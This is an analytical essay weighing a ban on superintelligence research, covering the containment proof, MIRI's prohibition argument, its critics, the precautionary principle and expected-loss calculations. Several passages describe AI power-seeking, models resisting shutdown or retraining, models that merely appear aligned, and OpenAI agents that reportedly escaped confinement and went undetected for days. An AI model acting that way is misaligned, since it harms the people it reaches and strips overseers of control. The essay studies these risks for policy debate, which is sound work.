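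But other evidence from the autumn of 2026 mostly supports them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers assessed five papers for which agents had both chosen the question and done the work. They scored the papers well for correctness and poorly for novelty, and thought most of them fit for a workshop but not for a main conference. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from a new test. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

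These findings are compatible with a doubling of speed at Anthropic. A company will work much faster than it used to if agents write the code, run the experiments and monitor training while people decide what is worth trying. But as long as people have to make those decisions, that tenth of the work limits how fast the rest can go. The case for an explosion therefore depends on whether AI acquires good research judgement. AI is currently clearly worse at this than at engineering, but OpenAI's account of its two Astra models suggests that the gap has begun to narrow. Chan and colleagues also cite a study in which AI was better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would work.

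### What the containment proof proves

In January 2021 Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues published a mathematical argument that nobody could contain a superintelligent system, "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained", in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Some news reports presented it as proof that people could never control a superintelligent machine, but the paper proved a narrower result.

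They built on a result that goes back to Turing in 1936. No program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

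Turing had shown that no checker can always tell whether a program will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to argue that no checker can always tell whether a program will harm people. For any harmless program, someone could write a second program that runs the first one and then does something harmful if the first one stops. The second program harms people only if the first one stops, so a perfect harm checker would also be a perfect checker for stopping.

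The proof is sound, but it has little to do with intelligence. The same reasoning rules out a perfect procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever delete a file, yet people write software that doesn't. The problem is hard because the procedure must give a correct answer for every program anyone could write, including ones designed to defeat it. It can be easy to tell that a particular program is harmless, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. Engineers can also write a program with a proof in mind from the start. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, did what its specification required.

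An imperfect checker can also be useful if it may answer "don't know" and its operators refuse to run any program that gets that answer. They would reject some safe programs, but Turing's result doesn't stop them from being right about the ones they accept.

A superintelligent system would still not be easy to contain. Nobody has a precise definition of harm that a computer could check, and developers cannot fully explain their own models. A capable system might also find weaknesses in its surroundings that the people containing it had missed, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. The 2021 proof means that a regulator can never have a single automatic test that can tell whether any given model is safe. The regulator could still require each developer to show that its own model is safe, and refuse permission when the developer can't.

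## The argument for prohibiting superintelligence research

Supporters of a prohibition think that no developer could show today that a superintelligent system would be safe, and that governments should therefore not let anyone build one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for prohibiting superintelligence research in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. They argue that building superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill every human being. Two months later, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with a defence of its main choices. They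 make a weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares, since they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers can reach superintelligence with present methods.
2. A superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.
3. Nobody now knows how to make such a system safe.
4. Rules milder than a prohibition would not prevent the catastrophe.
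5. Stopping would cost less than the risk of carrying on.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the book's argument as if it were a safety case, the structured argument engineers write to show that a system is safe enough to use. It divides the book's central claim into four subclaims, all of which must be true: present techniques can reach superintelligence, its goals will not favour human survival, it will overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure will be final. The paper notes that the case for a treaty requires two more subclaims, that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that countries need it now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for those two far less fully.

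Someone who gives each of the four subclaims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of catastrophe at about 41%. At 50% each, it falls to about 6%. So a reader can find every step plausible and still reject the claim in the book's title, though a 6% chance might be enough to justify a ban. Multiplying probabilities along a single chain can also understate the danger. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several writers who think critics wrongly treat the risk as a single sequence of events when there are many separate paths to disaster.

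### Present methods could reach it

*The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its views, gives further reasons to expect that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Programs that play the board game Go took about a year to advance from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best.

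Company leaders now talk as if superintelligence were close. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that early versions could be a couple of years away, according to Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*. In November Meta's AI chief wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams reported. That month a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, found with the company's model Claude. The community that maintains Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it after several independent checks. The proof is better evidence than either executive's statement, because people outside the company have confirmed it. But progress in mathematics, where computers can check the answers, may not carry over to other fields.

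In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent concept, because they argue that intelligence has no single scale on which machines could overtake us. They think the important thing is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always increased by using tools, including AI. They expect AI to far outperform people only in a few tasks, such as chess, where speed matters most. They think chance affects elections so much that trained people already forecast them nearly as well as possible.

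This objection is weaker than it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They mostly agree with the premise if "superintelligence" is replaced with "a system far more capable than any today", but they dispute that such a system would gain power over people. Nobody has shown that present methods will produce such a system, and Barrett and colleagues raise the same doubt about the trend of capability rising with compute and data. But the premise doesn't require an intelligence explosion, so it can be true even if the estimates of r turn out too high.

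### The result could be irreversible

A chess program captures its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win, without any hatred of them. MIRI expects a superintelligent system to treat people the same way. Whatever its goal, the system would be more likely to achieve it if it kept running, kept the same goal and acquired more resources. Anyone who might switch it off or retrain it would be an obstacle. People could also die as a side effect, if the system used land, energy or materials that they need to live. Philosophers call this the problem of power-seeking. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, treats it as one of the two most influential arguments for catastrophic risk.

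As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In a week they would do about two centuries of thinking. MIRI concedes that their experiments would not run 10,000 times faster, but the scientists could plan each one more carefully and so need fewer.

Scher and colleagues consider loss of control the worst of the dangers they list because it could be permanent. They think humanity could probably survive the others, including wars, mass unemployment and engineered diseases. The UK's AI Security Institute also gave "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" as a worst case in a December 2025 report, which the British politician Lord Hunt quotes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

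Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that powerful technologies spread slowly. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products with it, and both from people and organisations adopting those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines and trained workers differently. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let cars learn by crashing. If AI spreads this way, people will hand over power a little at a time and can stop when something goes wrong. They can also limit what each system can access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the interviewer Mounk that existential threats are a valid worry, but that he expects AI's effects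 to take decades.

This is a strong argument against sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker one against an AI system escaping human control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. A system acting on its own wouldn't have to wait either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 didn't need any company to reorganise its work around them. In a July 2026 keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that kind of break.

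Still, breaking into a company's servers is much easier than overpowering every government on Earth. The agents showed that AI systems can escape confinement, but not that they could keep control of anything against determined opposition. It is reasonable to claim that a superintelligent system could, because nobody knows its limits. MIRI goes much further and puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could answer all the serious objections to the book's case, but a prohibition doesn't require that much certainty.

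In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen (2025) writes that the basic problem with superintelligence is that it would give power to whoever has it and make dangerous technologies easier to build. He therefore thinks people who doubt that a machine would turn on its makers dismiss the danger too quickly. If he is right, even an obedient system could be dangerous, and solving alignment would not be enough to justify lifting the ban.

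### Nobody knows how to make it safe

Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour and can't set its goal directly. A model that behaves well may share their aims, or it may only have learned what earns a reward. MIRI compares this with choosing someone for a position of great power by watching them play a board game. The candidate knows you are watching and has nothing to gain by cheating, so you learn little about what they would do in office. Similarly, a weak AI cannot take over, so no test of it can show what a stronger one would do with a real opportunity. The first system that could take over would therefore be the first proper test, and MIRI thinks people might not survive a failure.

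Developers admit much of this ignorance. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has said that nobody there has a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), the company also warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this warning is consistent with what their researchers say.

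The usual answer is that nobody needs a complete solution in advance. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out Yann LeCun's version of this answer. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with developers first building a system about as clever as a cat, adding guardrails, then building something cleverer and improving the guardrails. He also expects many groups to be doing this at once, so if one system goes rogue, people can use the others against it.

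Barrett and colleagues provide some support for this approach. Besides the book, they examined a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people, even though the agent might secretly work against the company. They found that they could base much of a safety argument on safeguards that don't depend on how capable the agent is, such as physical limits on the robots. Where a system is too new for anyone to judge, they recommend deploying it gradually so that people learn from each step. They also point to research that could replace today's training methods with safer ones, including a July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues on an honest, "disinterested" predictor. The book's claim is about current techniques, so it would not cover such a system.

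The Hugging Face incident is evidence for both sides. Nobody died, and OpenAI responded by slowing down and introducing automated monitors and rules for stopping a run, as LeCun would expect. But according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026), the attack went on for days, and nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Developers can only learn from mistakes they notice, and a more capable system would presumably hide its mistakes better.

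Nobody can safely rehearse a takeover, but engineers often build things they cannot fully test. Regulators license new reactor designs before any have been built, relying on similar reactors, tests of components and mature theory. Barrett and colleagues argue that superintelligence has no such predecessors or theory, so experts can judge only the quality of the reasoning. Advancing in small steps could supply some of what is missing, if there is time to study each one. If AI research became ten times faster, as in Chan and colleagues' example, there would be very little time for this.

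Some developers hope that AI will do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies were far more careful than they are today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. AI systems may become too dangerous to trust before they are capable enough to solve the problem.

Roman Yampolskiy is even more pessimistic, and compares permanent control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. The worry is that small risks accumulate. A 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. But no known law rules out safe AI the way physics rules out perpetual motion. The annual risk could also fall as engineers learn. If it started at 1% and halved every ten years, the total risk would never exceed about 18%.

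### Milder rules would fall short

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when training will produce a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new models, which would be much more intrusive. They also doubt that better defences would be enough. Some attacks may always take fewer resources than defending against them, and even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the new tools first.

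Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that pre-release evaluations and export controls fall far short, because no technical solution is in sight. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he adds that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is too strong, because a slower pace gives alignment researchers more time. Scher and colleagues themselves think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough.

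They want to restrict research as well as the building of large systems, and they acknowledge that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third every year, so after five years a developer would need less than half a percent of the original amount. A limit on large training runs would then miss dangerous small ones, and inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers. Some advances also come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

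Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of control would fail and cause harm. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques of AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. A government that tried to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to license models, restrict what researchers publish and keep tightening the rules. They would rather strengthen society's defenses. Better email filters and browser protections, for instance, work against scams whether a person or an AI wrote them.

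Narayanan and Kapoor also propose a stricter standard of justification for what they call extraordinary interventions. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it relies on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people other than those who cause the harm, or avoids normal democratic procedure. They designed this standard mainly with misuse in mind, where a company sells a tool and a criminal abuses it. A ban on superintelligence clearly relies on undemonstrated harm. But legislatures could pass it in the ordinary way, and it would restrict the people creating the danger, since the system they built would do the harm.

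Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that a ban must be worldwide, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor start from a similarly short lead and conclude that societies should prepare for everyone to have these capabilities. Scher and colleagues think a worldwide ban is possible because frontier training still requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Stronger defences are worth having in either case, but they work best when the defenders have AI as good as the attackers', and they might not help against a system that outperforms everyone.

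This is the weakest of the five premises because it is a prediction about how well every alternative would work, including some that governments have hardly tried, such as compulsory pacing with outside evaluators inside the companies. The evidence shows that each milder rule could fail, but a prohibition could fail too.

### Stopping would cost less than the risk

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful capabilities and America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create openings for authoritarian abuse. Barrett and colleagues add that a halt could delay a cure for cancer or a working fusion reactor by many years. The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a country could leave a treaty and resume development.

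Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), a reply to Miotti, suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and asking which is more plausible. Someone could use AI to design a lethal virus, but the same AI might produce a vaccine against every such virus. AI might also help prevent asteroid strikes, famine or runaway climate change, and a ban could remove these protections.

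Developing a vaccine probably doesn't require a system that outperforms all humans at nearly everything. Scher and colleagues would allow existing models to stay in use and new specialised ones to be developed. But they would also forbid training new general models that are well below superintelligence, so the ban would give up some of the benefits of ordinary AI.

They reply to the concern about authoritarian abuse that the present course is worse, because whoever first built an *aligned* superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. This reply is in tension with the premise that nobody knows how to align one. A single system can't both obey a dictator and escape everyone's control, but a government that doesn't know which will happen can reasonably fear both.

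### Jonas, precaution and the urn

Most people would not refuse a medical treatment just because it had a small chance of going wrong. Supporters of prohibition therefore need a reason to treat a risk to everyone differently from ordinary risks, and can draw on three well-known ideas.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology had made older ethics inadequate, because our actions now affect people far in the future. He proposed a new rule, that we should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He thought that when predictions conflict and the stakes are this high, we should give more weight to the prediction of disaster. In his view, people may gamble with their own lives, but they may not gamble with humanity's existence to make life better, only to avert an even greater evil.

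Jonas's rule would forbid building superintelligence for the sake of wealth or cures if it might end humanity. It would also forbid a future in which people survive as the pets of machines, since that is hardly genuine human life. But Jonas doesn't say how likely such outcomes must be before the rule applies. Almost any powerful technology could conceivably lead to extinction, so a rule that ignores likelihood would forbid too much.

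The precautionary principle is more familiar to governments. In its weak form, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. In its strong form, anyone who wants to do something that might be dangerous must first show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, comes close to this by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

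The weak form supports safety research, reporting and monitoring, and it could support a ban if that did more good than harm. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence uses the strong form, since development would stay illegal until scientists agreed it was safe.

Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't uninvent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom thinks is largely luck. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven, cities might not have survived the discovery. He hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless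 the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at coordinating between countries.

If superintelligence is a black ball, avoiding it means never drawing it. But the urn metaphor fits a ban imperfectly, because someone drawing from an urn can't see the colours, while a ban on one technology assumes we already know which ball is black. Bostrom himself doubted that halting technological progress in general was feasible or desirable, and preferred to delay dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. He also discussed constant surveillance of everyone as a way to survive a black ball, so a reader who accepts his hypothesis might end up supporting controls much harsher than a ban on superintelligence.

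### Whether precaution forbids the ban as well

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions. Banning a pesticide may expose people to insect-borne disease, and allowing it may poison them. People who think the principle gives a clear answer have usually considered only one of the two risks.

A ban on superintelligence fails this test. It could leave humanity without the only tool that could stop some future pandemic. Governments might use the inspections to build a lasting dictatorship. Nobody can prove that neither will happen, so the strong principle forbids the ban just as it forbids superintelligence.

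The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to repair the principle in 2006 by limiting when it applies. He argued that we should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if we have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the extra gains we give up, and face an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. He also excluded unrealistic dangers. Superintelligence fits the first condition well, because estimates of the risk are little more than organised guesses. The second condition is much harder to meet, because somebody dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure cares a great deal about the extra gains.

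Precaution still gives some support to a ban, because the two dangers are not equally direct. Superintelligence might kill everyone by its own actions. A ban would lead to that outcome only if another threat arrived that superintelligence would have stopped and nothing weaker could. A country can also correct a mistaken ban, although it can't bring back people who died waiting, and a surveillance system might prove hard to remove. This is a reason to prefer a ban that governments have to review. Deciding whether to ban the research still requires some idea of how large each risk is.

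In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord roughly estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from unaligned AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and about one in a million from asteroids. On those estimates, a superintelligence would add more risk than it removed, even if it eliminated all risk from pandemics and asteroids. It would reduce the total risk by eliminating them if the danger from AI were only one in a thousand.

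### A 10% chance and a 0.1% chance

If building superintelligence within the next decade has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss (deaths multiplied by their probability) is 800 million lives. With a 0.1% chance, it is 8 million.

Scher and colleagues say that regulators control nuclear risks hundreds of times less likely than this, but they give no figures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is that a reactor should have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a large early release of radiation. If all of the world's roughly 440 reactors just met that benchmark, there would be one such release about every 230 years. If each release eventually killed 10,000 people, which is within the range of estimates for Chernobyl, the expected loss would be 44 deaths a year worldwide. The historical rate has been about ten times the benchmark,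 with two large releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years.

The harm from a ban is harder to estimate, so the following figure is only an illustration. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year ban would result in 120 million additional deaths.

| | 10% chance of extinction | 0.1% chance of extinction |
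| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 8 million |
| Average per year over a decade | 80 million | 800,000 |
| Compared with reactors at the benchmark | About 1.8 million times as many | About 18,000 times as many |
| Net effect of a ban that removes all the risk | 680 million lives saved | 112 million lives lost |
| Net effect of a ban that removes half the risk | 280 million lives saved | 116 million lives lost |

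The case for a long ban therefore depends heavily on the probability of extinction. With these assumptions, a fully effective ban breaks even at a 1.5% chance, and one that removes half the risk breaks even at 3%. Someone who accepts the median answers in the surveys of AI researchers would favour the ban, while LeCun would oppose it. The break-even point would be lower if the estimated benefits were smaller or if a shorter ban achieved as much.

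Counting future generations can reverse the result. If 100 million people would otherwise be born every year for the next 2,000 years, extinction would also prevent 200 billion lives. A 0.1% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 200 million future lives, more than would be lost because of the ban. But with a long enough future, avoiding even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice. The same reasoning would justify *building* superintelligence if it had a slightly better chance of preventing extinction from another cause. The answer then depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

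The comparison with nuclear power hardly depends on which figure is right. Even at 0.1%, the expected loss is thousands of times greater than regulators accept from all the world's reactors combined. To meet the same standard, a developer would have to show that the chance of extinction over the decade was below about 1 in 18 million. Superintelligence might bring much larger benefits than nuclear power, which could justify a higher limit. But a nuclear operator has to support its figure with evidence before it starts the reactor, and no AI developer has a method for showing that the chance is 0.1% rather than 10%.

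## The arguments for free inquiry and continued research

Someone can accept that superintelligence might kill everyone and still oppose a ban on research towards it. Some opponents think a ban would violate scientists' freedom, or that too many people would die because of the delay. Others think researchers must study very capable systems to make them safe, or that anyone powerful enough to enforce the ban would be dangerous too.

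### Mill on silencing opinions

John Stuart Mill wrote the classic defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that nobody is infallible, so an opinion the authorities silence may be true. Even a mostly false opinion may contain some truth that everyone else has missed. He also thought that people who never hear their beliefs challenged come to hold them as prejudices and eventually forget what they mean.

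The argument from fallibility also assumes that people can find and correct their mistakes. *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi, 2012) quotes Mill's view that they do so by "discussion and experience". Silencing an opinion removes one way of finding out that it was right.

This is a strong reason to let people say that the warnings about AI are wrong or that a ban would be a mistake, but a weaker reason to let them build superintelligence. A defender of research could fairly reply that experience includes trying things out, so a ban on experiments also stops people from correcting their errors. But people can only learn from a mistake if they survive it, and a developer who wrongly believes that a system is safe might not get a second attempt.

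### Cohen's demand for a principle

Carl Cohen, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argued in "When May Research Be Stopped?" (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1977) that anyone who wants to stop a line of research must state a general principle and accept whatever else it forbids. Biologists and the public were then arguing about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Cohen thought that no acceptable principle would stop that work.

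His challenge is a good test of any proposed ban. A rule against all research that somebody might misuse would end much of chemistry, and a rule against research with unforeseeable results would end most of science. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can propose a narrower principle, that governments may stop an experiment that has a substantial chance of killing huge numbers of people who never agreed to it. That principle would allow nearly all of science, including most machine learning. An opponent who accepts it has to argue that the danger from superintelligence is too small for the principle to apply.

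The wider proposals do less well on Cohen's test. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. A paper on such algorithms doesn't kill anyone by itself, so the treaty's supporters need a broader principle, perhaps that governments may stop work that makes it much easier for others to cause a catastrophe. That principle might be defensible, but it could also cover faster chips and much of ordinary computer science.

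### Kitcher's argument from Mill's own principles

Kitcher (2001), in *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, argues that Mill's principles can count *against* some research. Mill valued free discussion because it helps people choose how to live and pursue that life, as long as they don't stop others from doing the same. Research might take this freedom away from people who already have less of it. Kitcher's main examples are studies of whether race or sex differences in ability are innate. He thinks scientists should not do such research if five conditions hold:

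1. Apparent evidence that a disadvantaged group is naturally less able would revive an old prejudice, while evidence against the claim would barely weaken it.
2. The revived prejudice would make the group's lives worse, for instance because governments would cut programmes that help them.
3. People tend to overestimate the evidence for the claim.
4. The research will probably be inconclusive, leaving the claim about as likely to be true as false.
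5. The bias is so strong that most people will treat this inconclusive evidence as near proof.

Under these conditions the group can expect to lose from the research and has no realistic prospect of gaining. Kitcher considers the objection that scientists have a duty to seek the truth. He answers that the duty to protect people who are already badly off is less controversial, and that this kind of research is unlikely to find the truth anyway.

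He nevertheless opposes an official ban, because he thinks prejudiced people would conclude that the government was hiding an unpleasant truth and the researchers could present themselves as heirs of Galileo. Withdrawing public money would have much the same effect. He also doubts that scientists will restrain themselves, because the bias that makes the research harmful also affects their judgement. He still holds that they have a moral duty to refrain, though he expects many of the relevant researchers to ignore it.

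Kitcher's critics attack both halves of this position. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2005) finds some of the argument's key premises unconvincing and rejects it. The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin object that if conscientious researchers leave a field, people who care less about equality will take it over. From the other side, Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, argues that Kitcher's objection to bans applies equally to informal standards, because anyone who sees a law as a cover-up will see a scientific community's disapproval the same way. Victor adds that only the law protects the vulnerable group.

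Eigi looks for a way to deal with harmful research without restricting it. She draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a scientific community produces knowledge only if it meets four conditions, at least to some degree. The community needs public places for criticism, shared standards for judging that criticism, a willingness to change in response to it, and equal intellectual authority among its members. Other scientists can refuse to accept the results of a group that ignores its critics, without anyone forbidding the group's work. The French Academy of Sciences did something similar in the 1770s, when it stopped considering papers on perpetual motion machines.

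This remedy suits Kitcher's examples because a bad study does much less damage once people stop believing it. A superintelligent system could do harm whatever people believed about it. Criticism could still expose a flaw in a developer's safety argument before the system runs, but only if critics can see the evidence, and AI companies keep much of theirs secret.

Kitcher's reason for opposing bans is also less convincing here. A ban on building a dangerous machine doesn't imply that the authorities are hiding an embarrassing fact, though some people would suspect a secret government project. Kitcher imagines research showing that a certain mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish explodes with more force than the Hiroshima bomb, and supposes that even firm believers in free science might agree not to pursue it. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, Mill's harm principle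 supports a ban on building it more directly than it supports limits on research into race.

### The right to science and free speech

The freedom to do research also has some legal protection. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, adopted in 1966, governments recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and agree to respect the freedom that research requires. The covenant allows limits if they are set by law, are compatible with the nature of the right, and serve only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In 2020 the United Nations committee that interprets the covenant endorsed precaution against unacceptable harm, but added that precaution should not block beneficial progress.

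Both opponents and supporters of a ban on AI research can appeal to the right to science. A patient can claim a share in the cures that AI might bring, and a government can defend a ban as protecting the general welfare. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognizes the right, would at least require a clear law and a good reason for the ban. It does not bind the United States, which signed it in 1977 but never ratified it.

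American researchers would rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech. Victor places research somewhere between thinking and doing. US courts protect some conduct that expresses a message, such as burning a flag in protest, but the message a scientist expresses by growing bacteria is hard to identify. Victor quotes the legal scholar Irwin, who says that an experiment applies scientific ideas and does not communicate them. Papers, talks and grant applications do communicate ideas, so a government has more freedom to regulate an experiment than to regulate the article about it.

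Computer code is both speech and a tool. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order was aimed at what the program did. Model weights are a harder case than source code because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers the way a programmer can by reading code.

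A ban on very large training runs would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because the government could justify it by the danger of the finished system. A ban on publishing better algorithms would be much less likely to survive, because courts are especially hostile to orders that stop publication in advance. In 1979 a judge did temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case once similar information had appeared elsewhere. The publication ban, which is the part of the draft treaty that does worst on Cohen's test, would therefore also be the hardest to defend in an American court.

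### Lives lost by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that most of them might have lived much longer if superintelligence had already produced cures for disease and ageing. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

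His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, launching gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97%.

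Hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of extinction, and Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting one. His threshold is that high because he assumes an enormous gain in lifespan and compares it with a *permanent* ban. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

A more useful version of the model asks how long to wait. Safety research gradually reduces the risk of a launch, but people die in the meantime. If t is the number of years of delay, P(t) the chance of extinction at launch and m the annual death rate before it, the expected remaining life of someone alive today is:

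E(t) = (1 − e^(−mt)) / m + e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t)) × 1,400

The first part is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Bostrom sets m at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match the 40 years people have left.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. After ten years, the risk has fallen to 17%, and 78% of the people now alive are still living. Everyone now alive, including those who died, has lived an average of 8.8 years during the wait. The expected total is 8.8 + 0.78 × 0.83 × 1,400, or about 909 years using unrounded figures, compared with 700 for launching at once.

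| Wait before launch | Expected years if the risk starts at 10% | Expected years if the risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,260 | 700 |
| 10 years | 1,061 | 909 |
| 20 years | 855 | 813 |
| 50 years | 429 | 429 |
| Never | 40 | 40 |

With these figures, the best delay is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and no delay at all if it starts below about 19%. The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly pointless. Bostrom also points out that people who are old, ill or poor have the least to lose from an early launch. Someone with terminal cancer, for example, can't wait decades for a safer one as a healthy 20-year-old can.

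The assumed death rate makes short delays look worse than they are. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day, while the model assumes 2.5%. The model's figure is higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people have decades to live before their risk becomes high. Using 0.75% in the same formula changes the best choice at a 10% starting risk from launching immediately to waiting about five years.

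### Who else counts

A more basic objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. In his model, the only loss from extinction is the years those people would have lived. He notes that P could equally stand for the *fraction* of humanity that dies. In the model, a 10% chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues would think the chance of extinction much worse, because if one person in ten died, the survivors could still have descendants.

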